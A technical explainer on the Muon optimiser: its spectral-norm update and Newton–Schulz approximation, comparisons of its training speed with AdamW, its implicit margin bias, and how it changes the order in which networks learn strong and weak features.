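Muon treats a layer's weights as a matrix rather than a list of numbers. The layer multiplies its input by this matrix, so a natural measure of the size of an update $D$ is the spectral norm $\lVert D\rVert_{\mathrm{op}}$, the largest factor by which $D$ can stretch a vector. This norm bounds how much the update can change the layer's output for an input of a given length.

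The singular value decomposition $G = U\Sigma V^\top$ writes a gradient matrix as a set of stretches along perpendicular directions. The diagonal entries $\sigma_i$ of $\Sigma$, the singular values, are the stretch factors. For an update $D$ with spectral norm at most 1, the alignment with the gradient is

$$\langle G, D\rangle = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i^\top D\, v_i \ \le\ \sum_i \sigma_i,$$

because no $u_i^\top D v_i$ can exceed 1. The choice $D = UV^\top$ makes all of them equal to 1, so steepest descent in the spectral norm takes the step $-\eta\, UV^\top$. This keeps the directions of the gradient and sets all its nonzero singular values to 1.

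The three methods give different updates when the gradient is the matrix with rows (3, 1) and (1, 3). This matrix multiplies the vector (1, 1) by 4 and the vector (1, −1) by 2. The Frobenius norm in the table is the Euclidean norm of a matrix's entries.

| Norm | Step, up to sign and scale | Stretch along (1, 1) | Stretch along (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frobenius (gradient descent) | (3, 1), (1, 3) | 4 | 2 |
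| $\ell_\infty$ (sign descent) | (1, 1), (1, 1) | 2 | 0 |
| Spectral (idealised Muon) | (1, 0), (0, 1) | 1 | 1 |

Sign descent does not move in the weaker direction here, although it may with other gradients. Muon moves equally far in the weak and strong directions, so researchers ask whether it reduces simplicity bias, the tendency to learn the strongest or simplest features first.

Muon is also closely related to Shampoo. With no running averages, Shampoo's two matrices are $GG^\top$ and $G^\top G$, and its update is

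$$(GG^\top)^{-1/4}\, G\, (G^\top G)^{-1/4} = U\,\Sigma^{-1/2}\,\Sigma\,\Sigma^{-1/2}\,V^\top = UV^\top.$$

Bernstein and Newhouse pointed out this connection. Muon gets the same direction without storing Shampoo's matrices, and it needs less memory than AdamW because it keeps only one running average.

### Muon's update, step by step

Keller Jordan and colleagues introduced Muon in 2024. Computing an exact singular value decomposition at every step would be expensive for large matrices, so Muon approximates $UV^\top$ using only matrix multiplications. Wu, Mansouri and Zhu (2026), in *From Spectral to Frobenius*, set out the algorithm, here without weight decay or rescaling:

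1. **Average the gradients.** Update the running average $M_t = \beta M_{t-1} + (1-\beta) G_t$, then mix in the current gradient again: $N_t = \kappa M_t + (1-\kappa) G_t$. By default, $\beta = \kappa = 0.95$.
2. **Normalise.** Set $X = N_t / (\lVert N_t\rVert_F + \varepsilon)$ with $\varepsilon = 10^{-7}$, so that every singular value lies between 0 and 1.
3. **Orthogonalise.** Apply this Newton–Schulz iteration five times:
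$$X \leftarrow 3.4445\,X - 4.7750\,(XX^\top)X + 2.0315\,(XX^\top)^2 X.$$
4. **Move.** Set $W_{t+1} = W_t - \eta X$.

If $X = USV^\top$, then $(XX^\top)X = US^3V^\top$. The iteration therefore leaves $U$ and $V$ alone and replaces each singular value $s$ by

$$p(s) = 3.4445\,s - 4.7750\,s^3 + 2.0315\,s^5.$$

The simpler cubic $\tfrac32 s - \tfrac12 s^3$ would eventually bring every positive singular value to 1, but it acts slowly on small ones. Five iterations of the cubic raise a singular value of 0.001 to only 0.0076, while five iterations of Muon's polynomial raise it to 0.47.

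Gaining this speed reduces accuracy. Jordan (2024) explains in a code comment that the coefficients are chosen to make the slope at zero as steep as possible, even though the iteration then no longer converges to 1. For example, normalising the matrix with 2 and 1 on its diagonal gives singular values of 0.89 and 0.45. Over the five iterations, the larger one goes to 0.83, 0.93, 0.77, 1.02 and finally 0.69, while the smaller one ends at 1.11, so the direction with the larger gradient gets the smaller step.

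Muon usually trains only the hidden layers' weight matrices, while AdamW trains the rest, such as the token embeddings and the output layer. The AdamW part has its own learning rate, but *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (2026) found that this rate hardly matters in pretraining. Varying it from half to 2.8 times the value tuned for AdamW changed the best loss of 60-million-parameter models by at most 0.021 nats (units of natural-log loss), which is less than Muon's lead over AdamW of 0.03 to 0.20 nats.

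Many implementations also rescale the update. An orthogonal matrix with $A$ rows and $B$ columns has entries of typical size $1/\sqrt{\max(A,B)}$, which is about 0.016 for a 4,096-by-4,096 layer. PyTorch has an option to multiply the learning rate by $0.2\sqrt{\max(A,B)}$, which brings the typical entry to 0.2, close to that of an AdamW update. According to PyTorch's documentation, developers can then reuse the learning rate and weight decay they tuned for AdamW.

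The best-known large model trained with Muon is Kimi K2, a language model that Moonshot AI released in 2025. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, report that it uses a variant called MuonClip and describe it as a notable exception in a field that still mostly trained with AdamW. By April 2026, the Princeton student report *Gram Newton-Schulz* described Muon as quickly becoming the optimiser of choice for large language models.

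### How much faster Muon trains

In early reports, Muon trained models about twice as fast as AdamW. Wen and colleagues argue that many of the speedups claimed for Muon and other new optimisers came from comparing them with a poorly tuned AdamW. Several of these comparisons had used the same recipe to train a 100-million-parameter model, and changing only AdamW's learning rate in that recipe made training up to twice as fast.

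For a fairer test, they tuned eleven optimisers separately, adjusting one hyperparameter at a time until no change gave a significant improvement. They measured speedup by how much more data AdamW would need to reach the same loss. The models had 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters and were trained on 20 to 160 tokens per parameter. Muon and other matrix-based methods were at most 1.4 times as fast as AdamW on the smaller models, and only about 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion parameters. The largest models trained with these methods also did no better on downstream tasks than those trained with AdamW. After training on 193 billion tokens, AdamW averaged 67.15 across ten benchmarks and Muon 66.98.

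Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, found no such decline. In their experiments, Muon, SOAP and Shampoo stayed about 1.4 times as efficient as AdamW from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. They tuned each optimiser on the smallest model, then scaled its learning rate and weight decay with model width using rules suited to that optimiser. When they instead scaled both settings for Muon as 1/width, which works well for AdamW, Muon's speedup over AdamW at 1.4 billion parameters fell below 1.1.

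This could explain the decline that Wen and colleagues saw. They also extrapolated hyperparameters to the largest models, but they checked the extrapolation with a full sweep only for AdamW. If the extrapolation was less accurate for Muon, that alone would have made Muon's speedup shrink with size. Qiu and colleagues checked all four optimisers on larger models and found that doubling or halving the learning rate or weight decay never helped. The two studies also used different batch sizes and amounts of data, so hyperparameters may not explain the whole difference between their results.

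Small tuning errors matter because loss falls very slowly as compute increases. Qiu and colleagues cite estimates in which loss is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.05, so a 2% difference in loss corresponds to about a 40% difference in compute, which is as large as the speedup they report.

The trend at larger sizes is still uncertain. Wen and colleagues fitted a curve to their results and predicted that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW on a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 20 tokens per parameter. But Khona and colleagues found that Muon beat AdamW on models trained on trillions of tokens, including an 8-billion-parameter model and mixture-of-experts models (which use only some of their parameters for each token) with up to 72 billion parameters. These runs used far more data and often much larger batches, both of which may favour Muon, so they don't directly refute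 the prediction. Khona and colleagues also chose their learning rates by matching update sizes, a rule that Qiu and colleagues reject because it makes the spectral norm of Muon's update grow with the width of the model.

Most of these figures count tokens or the compute used by the model itself, so they leave out Muon's extra matrix multiplications. Wen and colleagues cite earlier work that kept this overhead below 10% per step with a good implementation. A 10% overhead would reduce a speedup of 1.4 to about 1.27 and cancel a speedup of 1.1. *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (2025) finds that Muon offers better trade-offs between compute and training time than AdamW.

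### Why the bias depends on the loss

For mirror descent on squared loss, the gradients add up in the dual variables, so the endpoint is the perfect fit nearest to the starting point. Steepest descent in a general norm lacks this property because each step is a nonlinear function of the current gradient, and the sum of the steps is not the same as that function applied to the sum of the gradients.

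Gunasekar and colleagues show this with two training examples, $(1, 1, 1)$ with target 1 and $(1, 2, 0)$ with target 10. Starting from zero, steepest descent in the $\ell_{4/3}$ norm reached different perfect fits with different step sizes. Even with infinitesimal steps, it didn't reach the fit with the smallest norm.

Sign descent with very small steps can be worked out by hand on the same data. All three weights rise together to $1/3$, where the model fits the first example. The second example still pushes the first two weights up, so the model overshoots on the first example and the third weight turns back. Later the first weight also turns back. The run ends at about $(0.33, 4.83, -4.17)$, whose largest entry is 4.83. The perfect fit nearest to zero in this norm is $(1, 4.5, -4.5)$, whose largest entry is 4.5. Gradient descent can reverse direction in the same way, but its steps are always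 weighted sums of the inputs, so it still reaches the perfect fit nearest to zero in Euclidean distance.

Logistic-type losses behave differently. On separable data, Gunasekar and colleagues prove that steepest descent in any norm approaches the largest possible margin in that norm, from any starting point, as long as the steps are small enough. A continuous-time version of the argument is short. Let $s_n = y_n w^\top x_n$ be the score on example $n$ and $f(w) = \sum_n e^{-s_n}$ the exponential loss. Let $\gamma$ be the largest margin available to weights of norm 1, and let $u$ be weights that achieve it. Along $u$, the loss falls at the rate

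$$-\nabla f(w)^\top u = \sum_n e^{-s_n}\, y_n u^\top x_n \ \ge\ \gamma f(w).$$

Steepest descent moving at unit speed lowers the loss at least this fast, so after travelling a distance $t$ its loss is at most $f(w_0)\,e^{-\gamma t}$. No single term $e^{-s_n}$ can exceed the total, so every score is at least $\gamma t - \ln f(w_0)$. Meanwhile the norm of the weights is at most $\lVert w_0\rVert + t$. Once the scores are positive,

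$$\text{margin} \ \ge\ \frac{\gamma t - \ln f(w_0)}{\lVert w_0\rVert + t},$$

and the right-hand side approaches $\gamma$ as $t$ grows. The starting point matters less and less because the weights keep growing. With squared loss, the weights stop at a finite point and the start keeps its influence.

Suppose the only training example is $(1, 2)$ with a positive label. Among weights of Euclidean norm 1, the score $w_1 + 2w_2$ is largest along $(1, 2)$. When the largest entry may be at most 1, it is largest at $(1, 1)$. Gradient descent and sign descent approach these two directions:

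| Method | Direction | Euclidean margin | $\ell_\infty$ margin | Score at (1, −0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | (1, 2) | 2.24 | 2.50 | −0.6 |
| Sign descent | (1, 1) | 2.12 | 3.00 | 0.2 |

Each direction wins on its own margin, and they give opposite labels to the new point $(1, -0.8)$.

For some adaptive optimisers, the limit depends on more than a norm. AdaGrad divides each gradient entry by the square root of the sum of its past squares. Gunasekar and colleagues prove that with the exponential loss these sums stay finite, so early gradients continue to affect the preconditioner. The final direction can therefore depend on the starting point and the step size. Adam instead uses a running average of the squares, so the effect of early gradients gradually fades.

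### Margins in neural networks

Gronich and Vardi (2026), in *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks*, extend the margin results from linear classifiers to some neural networks. They study binary classification with a logistic-type loss, using continuous-time versions of the optimisers. Their theorems for methods with momentum need several assumptions:

- **The network** is smooth and, as in the mirror-flow result for networks, homogeneous, so scaling up its parameters only rescales its output. Standard ReLU networks aren't smooth, although squared ReLU networks are.
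- **The learning rate** shrinks fast enough, but not so fast that its total over training is finite. A rate proportional to $1/t$ qualifies.
- **The run** converges in direction, and the limiting direction classifies every training example correctly with a positive margin.
- **The optimiser** is an idealised version. Muon orthogonalises exactly, and Adam has no constant $\varepsilon$.

Under these assumptions, plus some technical conditions for Adam, the limiting direction satisfies the first-order (KKT) conditions for maximising a margin. Any maximum must satisfy these conditions, but in a nonlinear network other points can too, so the theorem doesn't guarantee the largest margin. The margin's norm is Euclidean for gradient descent with momentum, $\ell_\infty$ for Adam, and the largest spectral norm of any weight matrix for Muon.

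Momentum doesn't change these norms. Because the learning rate shrinks, the gradient's direction changes so slowly late in training that a running average of recent gradients points almost the same way as the current one.

When Muon trains the matrices $W_k$ and Adam trains the remaining parameters $u$, the norm is

$$\max\left\{ \frac{\eta_{\text{Adam}}}{\eta_{\text{Muon}}}\, \max_k \lVert W_k\rVert_{\mathrm{op}},\ \lVert u\rVert_\infty \right\}.$$

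The ratio of the two learning rates is therefore part of the geometry. Doubling Muon's learning rate makes large weight matrices count half as much in the norm, so a developer who tunes the two rates for speed also changes which margin the optimiser favours.

Gronich and Vardi tested the prediction by training two-layer networks to tell even from odd digits in 2,048 MNIST images. They trained each network until the loss reached $10^{-8}$ and averaged the results over ten random starts. Normalised gradient descent reached the largest Euclidean margin, and Muon reached the largest spectral margin. Adam and a momentum version of sign descent had the largest $\ell_\infty$ margins, with Adam slightly behind. The same pattern appeared with standard ReLU, which the main theorem doesn't cover. Throughout the second half of each run, the weights had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with their final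 direction, which supports the assumption that the direction converges.

### When practical Muon loses its spectral bias

Fan and colleagues proved in 2025 that Muon with exact orthogonalisation reaches the largest spectral margin on separable data in a linear model. In October 2026, Wu and colleagues proved that the practical algorithm, which uses a fixed number of Newton–Schulz iterations and a fixed positive $\varepsilon$, eventually approaches the largest Frobenius margin instead, as gradient descent does.

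The cause is the normalisation step. On separable data the gradient shrinks towards zero, so at some point $\varepsilon$ dominates the denominator $\lVert G\rVert_F + \varepsilon$. The matrix that enters the Newton–Schulz iteration is then roughly $G/\varepsilon$, and its singular values are tiny. Near zero, each iteration just multiplies by 3.4445, so five of them multiply by about 485. Muon's step becomes

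$$-\eta\, \frac{485}{\varepsilon}\, G,$$

which is a gradient descent step with a very large learning rate. Wu and colleagues show that the remaining differences from gradient descent add up to a finite amount. Since the weights grow without limit, a finite difference can't change their direction. They prove this with and without momentum for the logistic loss, and without momentum for the exponential loss.

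Adam has a similar weakness. Gronich and Vardi cite a 2021 result by Wang and colleagues that a version of Adam with a fixed $\varepsilon$ ends up favouring the Euclidean margin. They leave $\varepsilon$ out of their own analysis because it is usually negligible during real training.

Removing $\varepsilon$ isn't enough to restore Muon's spectral bias. Suppose the only training example is the positive matrix with 2 and 1 on its diagonal. The Frobenius margin is largest when the weights have the same 2-to-1 ratio, and the spectral margin is largest when the two diagonal weights are equal. With $\varepsilon = 0$ and a start at zero, every Muon step points in the same direction, with diagonal entries in the ratio 0.69 to 1.11, or about 0.62. The run keeps that ratio forever, so it reaches neither solution. Wu and colleagues work out several combinations:

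| Newton–Schulz iterations per step | Constant $\varepsilon$ | Polynomial | Margin in the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Fixed, positive | Cubic or Muon's | Frobenius |
| Fixed | Zero | Cubic or Muon's | Can be neither |
| Growing logarithmically | Fixed, positive | Cubic | Spectral |
| Growing logarithmically | Random, scaled to the gradient | Muon's | Spectral |

The extra iterations would be expensive. Under their schedule for the cubic, step 300,000 needs 63 Newton–Schulz iterations instead of Muon's usual five.

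In experiments on the diagonal example, Muon moved towards the 2-to-1 ratio for every positive $\varepsilon$, and sooner when $\varepsilon$ was larger. These runs used a step size of 0.05, larger than the theorem allows, so the effect doesn't seem to depend on the theorem's strict conditions. This matters because the theorem requires a step size below about $10^{-9}$ for the logistic loss with the default $\varepsilon$ and training inputs of Frobenius norm 1.

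This change would be hard to reach when training a language model. With the default $\varepsilon$ of $10^{-7}$, Muon acts like gradient descent only once the gradient's norm falls well below $10^{-7}$, but Wen and colleagues observed that gradient norms rose towards the end of pretraining as the learning rate decayed. Wu and colleagues' result also covers only linear models trained on the full dataset, so it doesn't establish that Muon loses its spectral character in practice.

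### Training that stops early

A limit theorem identifies the direction the weights approach, but they can still be very far from it when training stops. In the earlier example with the single positive point $(1, 2)$, we can run gradient descent on the exponential loss with a step size of 0.1. The limiting direction gives $(1, -0.8)$ a negative label whatever the starting weights. With starting weights $(1, 0)$, the model first gives it that label after about 22,600 steps. With starting weights $(2, 0)$, the model still labels the point positive after a million steps and first labels it negative after about 256 million, by which time the loss is below $10^{-8}$.

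The general bound from the margin proof is similarly weak over a realistic run. With a million training examples and weights starting at zero, it guarantees 90% of the largest margin only after the weights have moved a distance of $138/\gamma$. Every score is then at least 124, so the loss is at most about $10^{-54}$ per example. This is a worst case. In Gronich and Vardi's small networks, differences between optimisers appeared much earlier, though still only once the loss was tiny by ordinary standards.

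The margin theorems are at most an analogy for language-model pretraining, which also lacks the separable data they assume. The same words can have several plausible continuations, so no model can assign probability close to 1 to every next token, and the loss can't approach zero.

The norm does limit how far the weights can move, at every step and for any loss. Without weight decay, sign descent can't move any weight further than the sum of the learning rates over all steps so far, and exact Muon can't change a weight matrix by more than that sum in spectral norm. Practical Muon can slightly exceed this limit because the singular values of its updates are sometimes above 1.

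Weight decay turns this limit on movement into a limit on the weights themselves. If each step of sign descent also shrinks the weights by a factor $1 - \eta\lambda$, with $\eta\lambda$ below 1, then a weight no larger than $1/\lambda$ stays within that range:

$$|w_{k+1}| \ \le\ (1 - \eta\lambda)\,\frac{1}{\lambda} + \eta \ =\ \frac{1}{\lambda}.$$

With $\lambda = 0.1$, no weight that starts between −10 and 10 can leave that interval. The same calculation gives a bound on the spectral norm of each weight matrix under exact Muon. Gronich and Vardi cite a related result by Xie and Li (2024), who showed that the points AdamW converges to satisfy the first-order conditions for minimising the loss subject to a cap on the size of the largest weight. This result doesn't require separable data, so it is closer to how language models are trained than the margin theorems are.

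## How geometry changes the order in which features are learned

Two optimisers can learn the parts of a solution in different orders even when they end at the same model. Gradient descent from small weights learns strong features first and weak ones much later. This is one source of simplicity bias. Idealised Muon learns strong and weak features at the same rate, which leads to a better model on some datasets and a worse one on others.

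### Strong and weak components in a linear network

A two-layer linear network predicts $VUx$, where $U$ and $V$ are weight matrices. It can represent only linear functions, but it trains more like a deep network than a one-layer model does, because it multiplies weights together. If the inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance, the function to learn splits into separate components. Each component responds to one input direction and produces one output direction. Its strength $s$ is a singular value of the matrix of correlations between targets and inputs.

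Let $u$ and $v$ be the weights that the two layers give to one component. The network has then learned an amount $\sigma = uv$ of it, and the component adds $\tfrac12(s - uv)^2$ to the loss. In the limit of tiny steps, gradient descent changes $u$ at the rate $v(s - uv)$ and $v$ at the rate $u(s - uv)$. If the two start equal they stay equal, so

$$\frac{d\sigma}{dt} = 2\sigma(s - \sigma).$$

At first $\sigma$ grows exponentially at rate $2s$. Starting from a small $\sigma_0$, it reaches $s/2$ after a time of about $\ln(s/\sigma_0)/(2s)$. Apart from the slowly changing logarithm, the learning time is proportional to $1/s$.

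Spectral descent, which is Muon with exact orthogonalisation and no momentum, gives every component of the update the same size. Both $u$ and $v$ therefore grow at speed 1 until $uv = s$. Starting near zero, this gives

$$\sigma(t) = \min(t^2,\, s),$$

and the component finishes at time $\sqrt{s}$.

Suppose one component has strength 4, another has strength 1, and both start at $\sigma = 0.001$:

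| Method | Strong component reaches 99% | Weak component reaches 99% | Progress of the slower component when the faster one reaches 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 1.6 | 5.8 | 2% |
| Spectral descent | 2.0 | 1.0 | 25% |

The two methods measure time in different units, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

*To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) presents these two results together. It takes the gradient descent solution from a 2014 paper by Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, and credits the spectral descent solution to *How Muon's Spectral Design Benefits Generalization* (Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues, 2025). *Muon learns balanced solutions in matrix factorization without slow saddle-to-saddle dynamics* (Rhee, Simon and Karkada, 2026) also finds that the leading components grow at the same rate under Muon and that the weaker ones finish first.

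In this example, both methods converge to the same function because the data allow only one best answer. A difference partway through training therefore doesn't show that two optimisers will reach different solutions, as Sabanayagam and Lucey (2026) point out in *Optimizer Geometry Sets the Pace*.

### Saddle points and fine-tuning

Gradient descent is slow in the example because it passes close to a saddle point, where the gradient is zero even though the loss can still fall in some direction. Once the network has learned the strong component, the only remaining error is in the weak one. But the gradient for the weak component is proportional to its weights, which are still tiny, so the loss stays almost flat until they grow. With many components of different strengths, training passes from one saddle to the next.

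Jacobs, Zhou and Burkholz (2026), in *Never Saddle for Reparameterized Steepest Descent as Mirror Flow*, study how the delay depends on depth. They write each parameter $x$ of a linear model as a product of $L$ trainable weights. When gradient descent trains the weights with tiny steps, the product $x$ follows a mirror flow. When sign descent trains them, $x$ follows what they call a steepest mirror flow:

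$$\frac{d}{dt}\nabla R(x) = -\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla f(x)\big).$$

This is mirror flow with the gradient replaced by its sign. The potential $R$ depends on $L$, the starting weights and the optimiser. The theorem about the nearest perfect fit doesn't apply to sign descent, but the potential still determines how quickly $x$ can move away from zero.

If all the weights in a product are equal, gradient descent changes $x$ at a speed proportional to $|x|^{2-2/L}$ and sign descent at a speed proportional to $|x|^{1-1/L}$. With a constant gradient, and ignoring constant factors, growing from one millionth to 1 takes the following times:

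| Weights in the product | Gradient descent | Sign descent |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 14 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 297 | 3.0 |
| 4 | 1,998 | 3.9 |

Extra depth makes the saddle much harder for gradient descent to leave, while sign descent hardly slows down. Jacobs and colleagues argue that this helps explain why Adam, which resembles sign descent, often beats SGD in fine-tuning, where developers use small learning rates. They fine-tuned two image models, ResNet-18 and the transformer ViT-large, on CIFAR-10 and on a set of flower photographs. They also fine-tuned the language model BERT-base on MRPC, a test of whether two sentences mean the same. These are the validation accuracies, in per cent:

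| Model and data | SGD, small learning rate | SGD, tuned learning rate | Adam, small learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 19.2 | 93.6 | 95.2 |
| ResNet-18, flowers | 1.2 | 62.1 | 80.5 |
| ViT-large, CIFAR-10 | 73.3 | 99.1 | 99.3 |
| ViT-large, flowers | 1.0 | 98.9 | 99.4 |
| BERT-base, MRPC | 43.9 | 84.8 | 86.0 |

The first column overstates the effect of geometry. With a small learning rate, Adam still moves each weight by a fixed amount, but SGD's steps also shrink with the gradient, so the SGD models may have barely trained. Tuning SGD's learning rate closes most of the gap, and the 95% confidence intervals then overlap in two of the five rows. A large difference remains only for ResNet-18 on flowers.

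Jacobs and colleagues also measured the curvature of the loss after fine-tuning ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. With a small learning rate, SGD ended at a point with more and stronger negative curvature than Adam. Negative curvature means that the loss curves downwards in some direction, as it does at a saddle. This fits their explanation, but a model that had moved very little from its starting point could show the same pattern.

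### What noise and damping bring back

The equal-rate result assumes an exact gradient over the whole dataset. *From Parallel to Sequential* shows that noise from small batches can restore the order in which gradient descent learns. Suppose the gap between a component and its target is 4 for one component and 1 for another. Without noise, the sign of the gap is 1 in both cases, so both components move at the same speed. If we add random noise with a standard deviation of 10 before taking the sign, the average sign is 0.31 for the larger gap and 0.08 for the smaller one. The noise flips the sign more often when the gap is small, so the average step is roughly proportional to the gap, as it is in gradient descent.

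In a two-layer network with large noise, this gives the average dynamics

$$\frac{d\sigma}{dt} = \sqrt{\sigma}\,(s - \sigma).$$

Stronger components are again learned before weaker ones, but the separation is small. For components with strengths 4 and 1 that start near zero, the weak one is 82% complete when the strong one reaches 99%, compared with 2% under gradient descent. Adding layers increases the separation, and as the number of layers goes to infinity, the equation approaches the one for gradient descent with two layers.

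Noise can also change which solution training reaches. *From Parallel to Sequential* reports training a 20-layer diagonal linear network, where each coefficient is a product of 20 weights, on data from a target with five nonzero coefficients. Full-batch sign descent reached a low training loss but spread the solution over many coefficients. Sign descent with small batches, or with full batches and artificial noise, recovered the five correct ones.

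The effect was less clear in language models. *From Parallel to Sequential* used Muon to train a 162-million-parameter Llama model on 3.2 billion tokens with several batch sizes and measured effective rank, a smoothed count of the directions the weight matrices use. Quadrupling the batch size increased the total effective rank by only 0.6% with a fixed learning rate and by 0.3% when the learning rate grew with the batch. In an image transformer trained on ImageNet, larger batches raised the effective rank of the matrix that controls attention by about 42%. These measurements were taken after training, so they don't directly show the order in which features were learned.

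Sabanayagam and Lucey show that other optimisers don't simply rank between gradient descent and Muon. K-FAC without damping closes the gap to each target at a rate proportional to the gap, so the components of strength 4 and 1, starting near zero, reach 99% of their targets at almost the same time. Damping brings back gradient descent's slow start for components below a certain strength. Adam's constant $\varepsilon$ has a similar effect when gradients are very small. Shampoo starts with the same delay as gradient descent, but weak components later catch up because its accumulated gradients slow the components that were active earlier.

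They also study components that start above zero but are absent from the target. Idealised Muon removes these faster than gradient descent does. With two layers and a start at $\sigma = 0.01$, gradient descent takes 50 units of time to halve such a component, whereas idealised Muon reduces both weights from 0.1 to zero in 0.1 units.

This clean removal depends on tiny steps. Dragutinović and colleagues ran spectral descent with ordinary steps and found that a component oscillated around its target after the network had learned it. Orthogonalisation turns even a tiny remaining error into a full-sized step. Adding momentum didn't stop the oscillations in their experiments.

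### A digit and a pixel

Dragutinović and colleagues tested whether the order matters in a nonlinear network by giving a classifier two cues that always agreed during training. They added one bright pixel to each MNIST image, in a position that depended on the digit. A network could then classify an image by the digit's shape, the pixel's position, or both.

They trained a small convolutional network with two convolutional and two fully connected layers, choosing the best learning rate for each optimiser. Training used batches of 64 images and ten passes through the data. They then tested the network on images without the extra pixel and on images where the pixel belonged to a different digit. An answer can match at most one of the two cues in the conflicting images, so these images show which cue has more influence.

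The SGD model relied on the digit alone for much longer than the Muon model, which began to use the pixel earlier. Although both trained on the same images, by the end of training the digit had more influence on the SGD model and the pixel had more influence on the Muon model. The SGD result remained stable when Dragutinović and colleagues extended the run to 100 passes. They also fitted simple linear classifiers to the last hidden layer and found that each network represented both cues throughout training. The optimisers therefore changed how much weight the networks gave each cue, rather than whether they detected it.

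The equations for the linear network match the shape of these curves well, but they can't fully explain the final difference. In the linear example, the data determine the final strength of each component, so both optimisers end with the same strengths. Here, the cues agree on every training image, so the data don't determine how a network should weigh them.

Making the pixel brighter reversed which optimiser did better. Dragutinović and colleagues compared the highest accuracy each model reached during training, measured on images with no added pixel. SGD scored higher than Muon when the pixel was faint, because the digit was the dominant cue. When the pixel was bright, SGD learned the pixel first and Muon scored higher. The same reversal appeared on conflicting images when only 90% or 95% of the training images contained the pixel.

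The comparison is somewhat artificial because it uses the highest accuracy reached during training. To stop training at that point, a developer would need images without the misleading cue, and so would have to know what the cue was.

### Shared rules and separate memories

In a second test by Dragutinović and colleagues, a network can either share one rule across tasks or memorise it separately for each task. The test has seven input domains and seven output domains, which loosely stand for media such as text, images and sound. The underlying task is always to map the numbers 1 to 4 to four fixed vectors, but each input domain encodes the numbers differently. Each domain has its own linear encoder or decoder, and all share a hidden linear layer of 64 by 64 weights.

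During training, input domain $j$ appears only with output domains $j$ and $j+1$, wrapping round at the end. The network is therefore trained on 14 of the 49 possible pairings. It can fit these with one shared mapping, which also works for the other 35, or with a separate mapping for each pairing.

SGD and spectral descent both fitted the training pairings perfectly, but only the SGD network gave the right answers for the unseen pairings. The SGD network's shared layer had a rank of about 4, which matches the underlying task, while the spectral network's shared layer had a much higher effective rank.

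Gradient descent finds the shared mapping because every pairing that uses a pathway contributes to that pathway's gradient, so a pathway that serves many pairings grows faster than one that serves a single pairing. Growth is exponential at first, so the shared pathway can fit the data before the separate ones have grown much. Spectral descent removes this advantage by making pathways grow at the same speed however many pairings they serve. Small batches didn't restore the advantage here, even though each update used only one random example from each of the 14 pairings.

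Similar behaviour appears in attention, the part of a transformer that combines information from different positions in a sequence, usually with several heads working in parallel. Dragutinović and colleagues analyse a simplified linear version in which each head can learn one direction of the input. Gradient descent learns one head at a time, after a delay proportional to $1/\lambda^2$ for a direction with variance $\lambda$. Spectral descent trains all the heads together, in a time proportional to $\lambda^{-1/3}$ when the context is long. For variances of 8 and 1, the delays under gradient descent differ by a factor of 64, while the learning times under spectral descent differ by a factor of 2. The higher-variance direction still finishes first under spectral descent because it needs a smaller weight.

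They then trained a two-layer transformer with two heads per layer to count round a cycle of eight numbers. With a skip of 3, for example, a sequence runs 1, 4, 7, 2, 5, 8, 3, 6 and then repeats. Training covered a skip of 2 and two pairs of opposite skips, 1 and −1, and 3 and −3. They tested whether the model could also count with a skip of −2.

The model trained with SGD handled −2 almost as well as 2, while the one trained with Muon did poorly. The SGD model used one head more than the other, while the Muon model used both more equally. The result also held with three or four heads per layer, and when −1 was the missing skip. Neither weight decay nor introducing the skips gradually helped Muon.

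However, this advantage of SGD depended on details of the setup:

- **Loss.** The main test used squared error. With cross-entropy, which language models normally use, neither optimiser generalised to the missing skip, and SGD's loss eventually exploded.
- **Architecture.** Both optimisers also failed after Dragutinović and colleagues added layer normalisation or feed-forward layers, both of which are common in transformers.
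- **Size of the heads.** SGD struggled to generalise when each head had a rank of 8 or 4 instead of 12.
- **Other optimisers.** Adam and AdamW failed in the original setup too, so the problem wasn't specific to Muon.

The transformer result therefore shows what can happen, but it is a poor basis for predicting how Muon affects a large language model. The routing result has a clearer mechanism, but it comes from a fully linear network and a very small task.

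### Rare facts

Learning weak components quickly is useful when they contain information that the model needs. A fact may be weak only because it appears rarely in the training data. Suppose each fact links one input to one output, and a given fact makes up a fraction $f$ of the training examples. In the two-layer linear network, gradient descent then follows

$$\frac{d\sigma}{dt} = 2f\sigma(1 - \sigma).$$

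Under gradient descent, a fact that appears 100 times less often takes 100 times as long to learn. Under spectral descent, the learned strength of every fact grows as $t^2$ towards the same target, so the model learns common and rare facts in the same amount of time.

This agrees with experiments in *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* (2025), by Wang, Zhang and colleagues. According to Dragutinović and colleagues, Wang and Zhang's team tested transformers on biographical questions that appeared with different frequencies in training, and Muon did better than Adam. Vasudeva and colleagues studied classes of unequal size, and their analysis shows that spectral descent improves accuracy averaged over classes early in training.

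Even when every fact is equally common, a model may learn one part of each fact before the other. In *Muon Learns Facts Better*, Li, Di and colleagues (2026) study facts that combine a subject and a relation to give an answer, such as France and capital giving Paris. If there are 64 subjects and 16 relations, each relation appears in four times as many examples as each subject. A model that has learned only the relations can predict that the answer is a capital, but not which one.

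For a simplified transformer with linear attention, Li and colleagues prove that gradient descent takes longer to learn the subjects than the relations, by a factor that grows like $\sqrt{S/R}$ for $S$ subjects and $R$ relations. With 64 subjects and 16 relations, the factor is about 2, which matches their simulation. Under spectral descent, it is close to 1. Spectral descent is also faster at the end of training. Under gradient descent, the remaining error falls roughly in inverse proportion to training time, because confident predictions produce very small gradients. Spectral descent keeps its steps the same size, and the error falls exponentially in a power of the training time.

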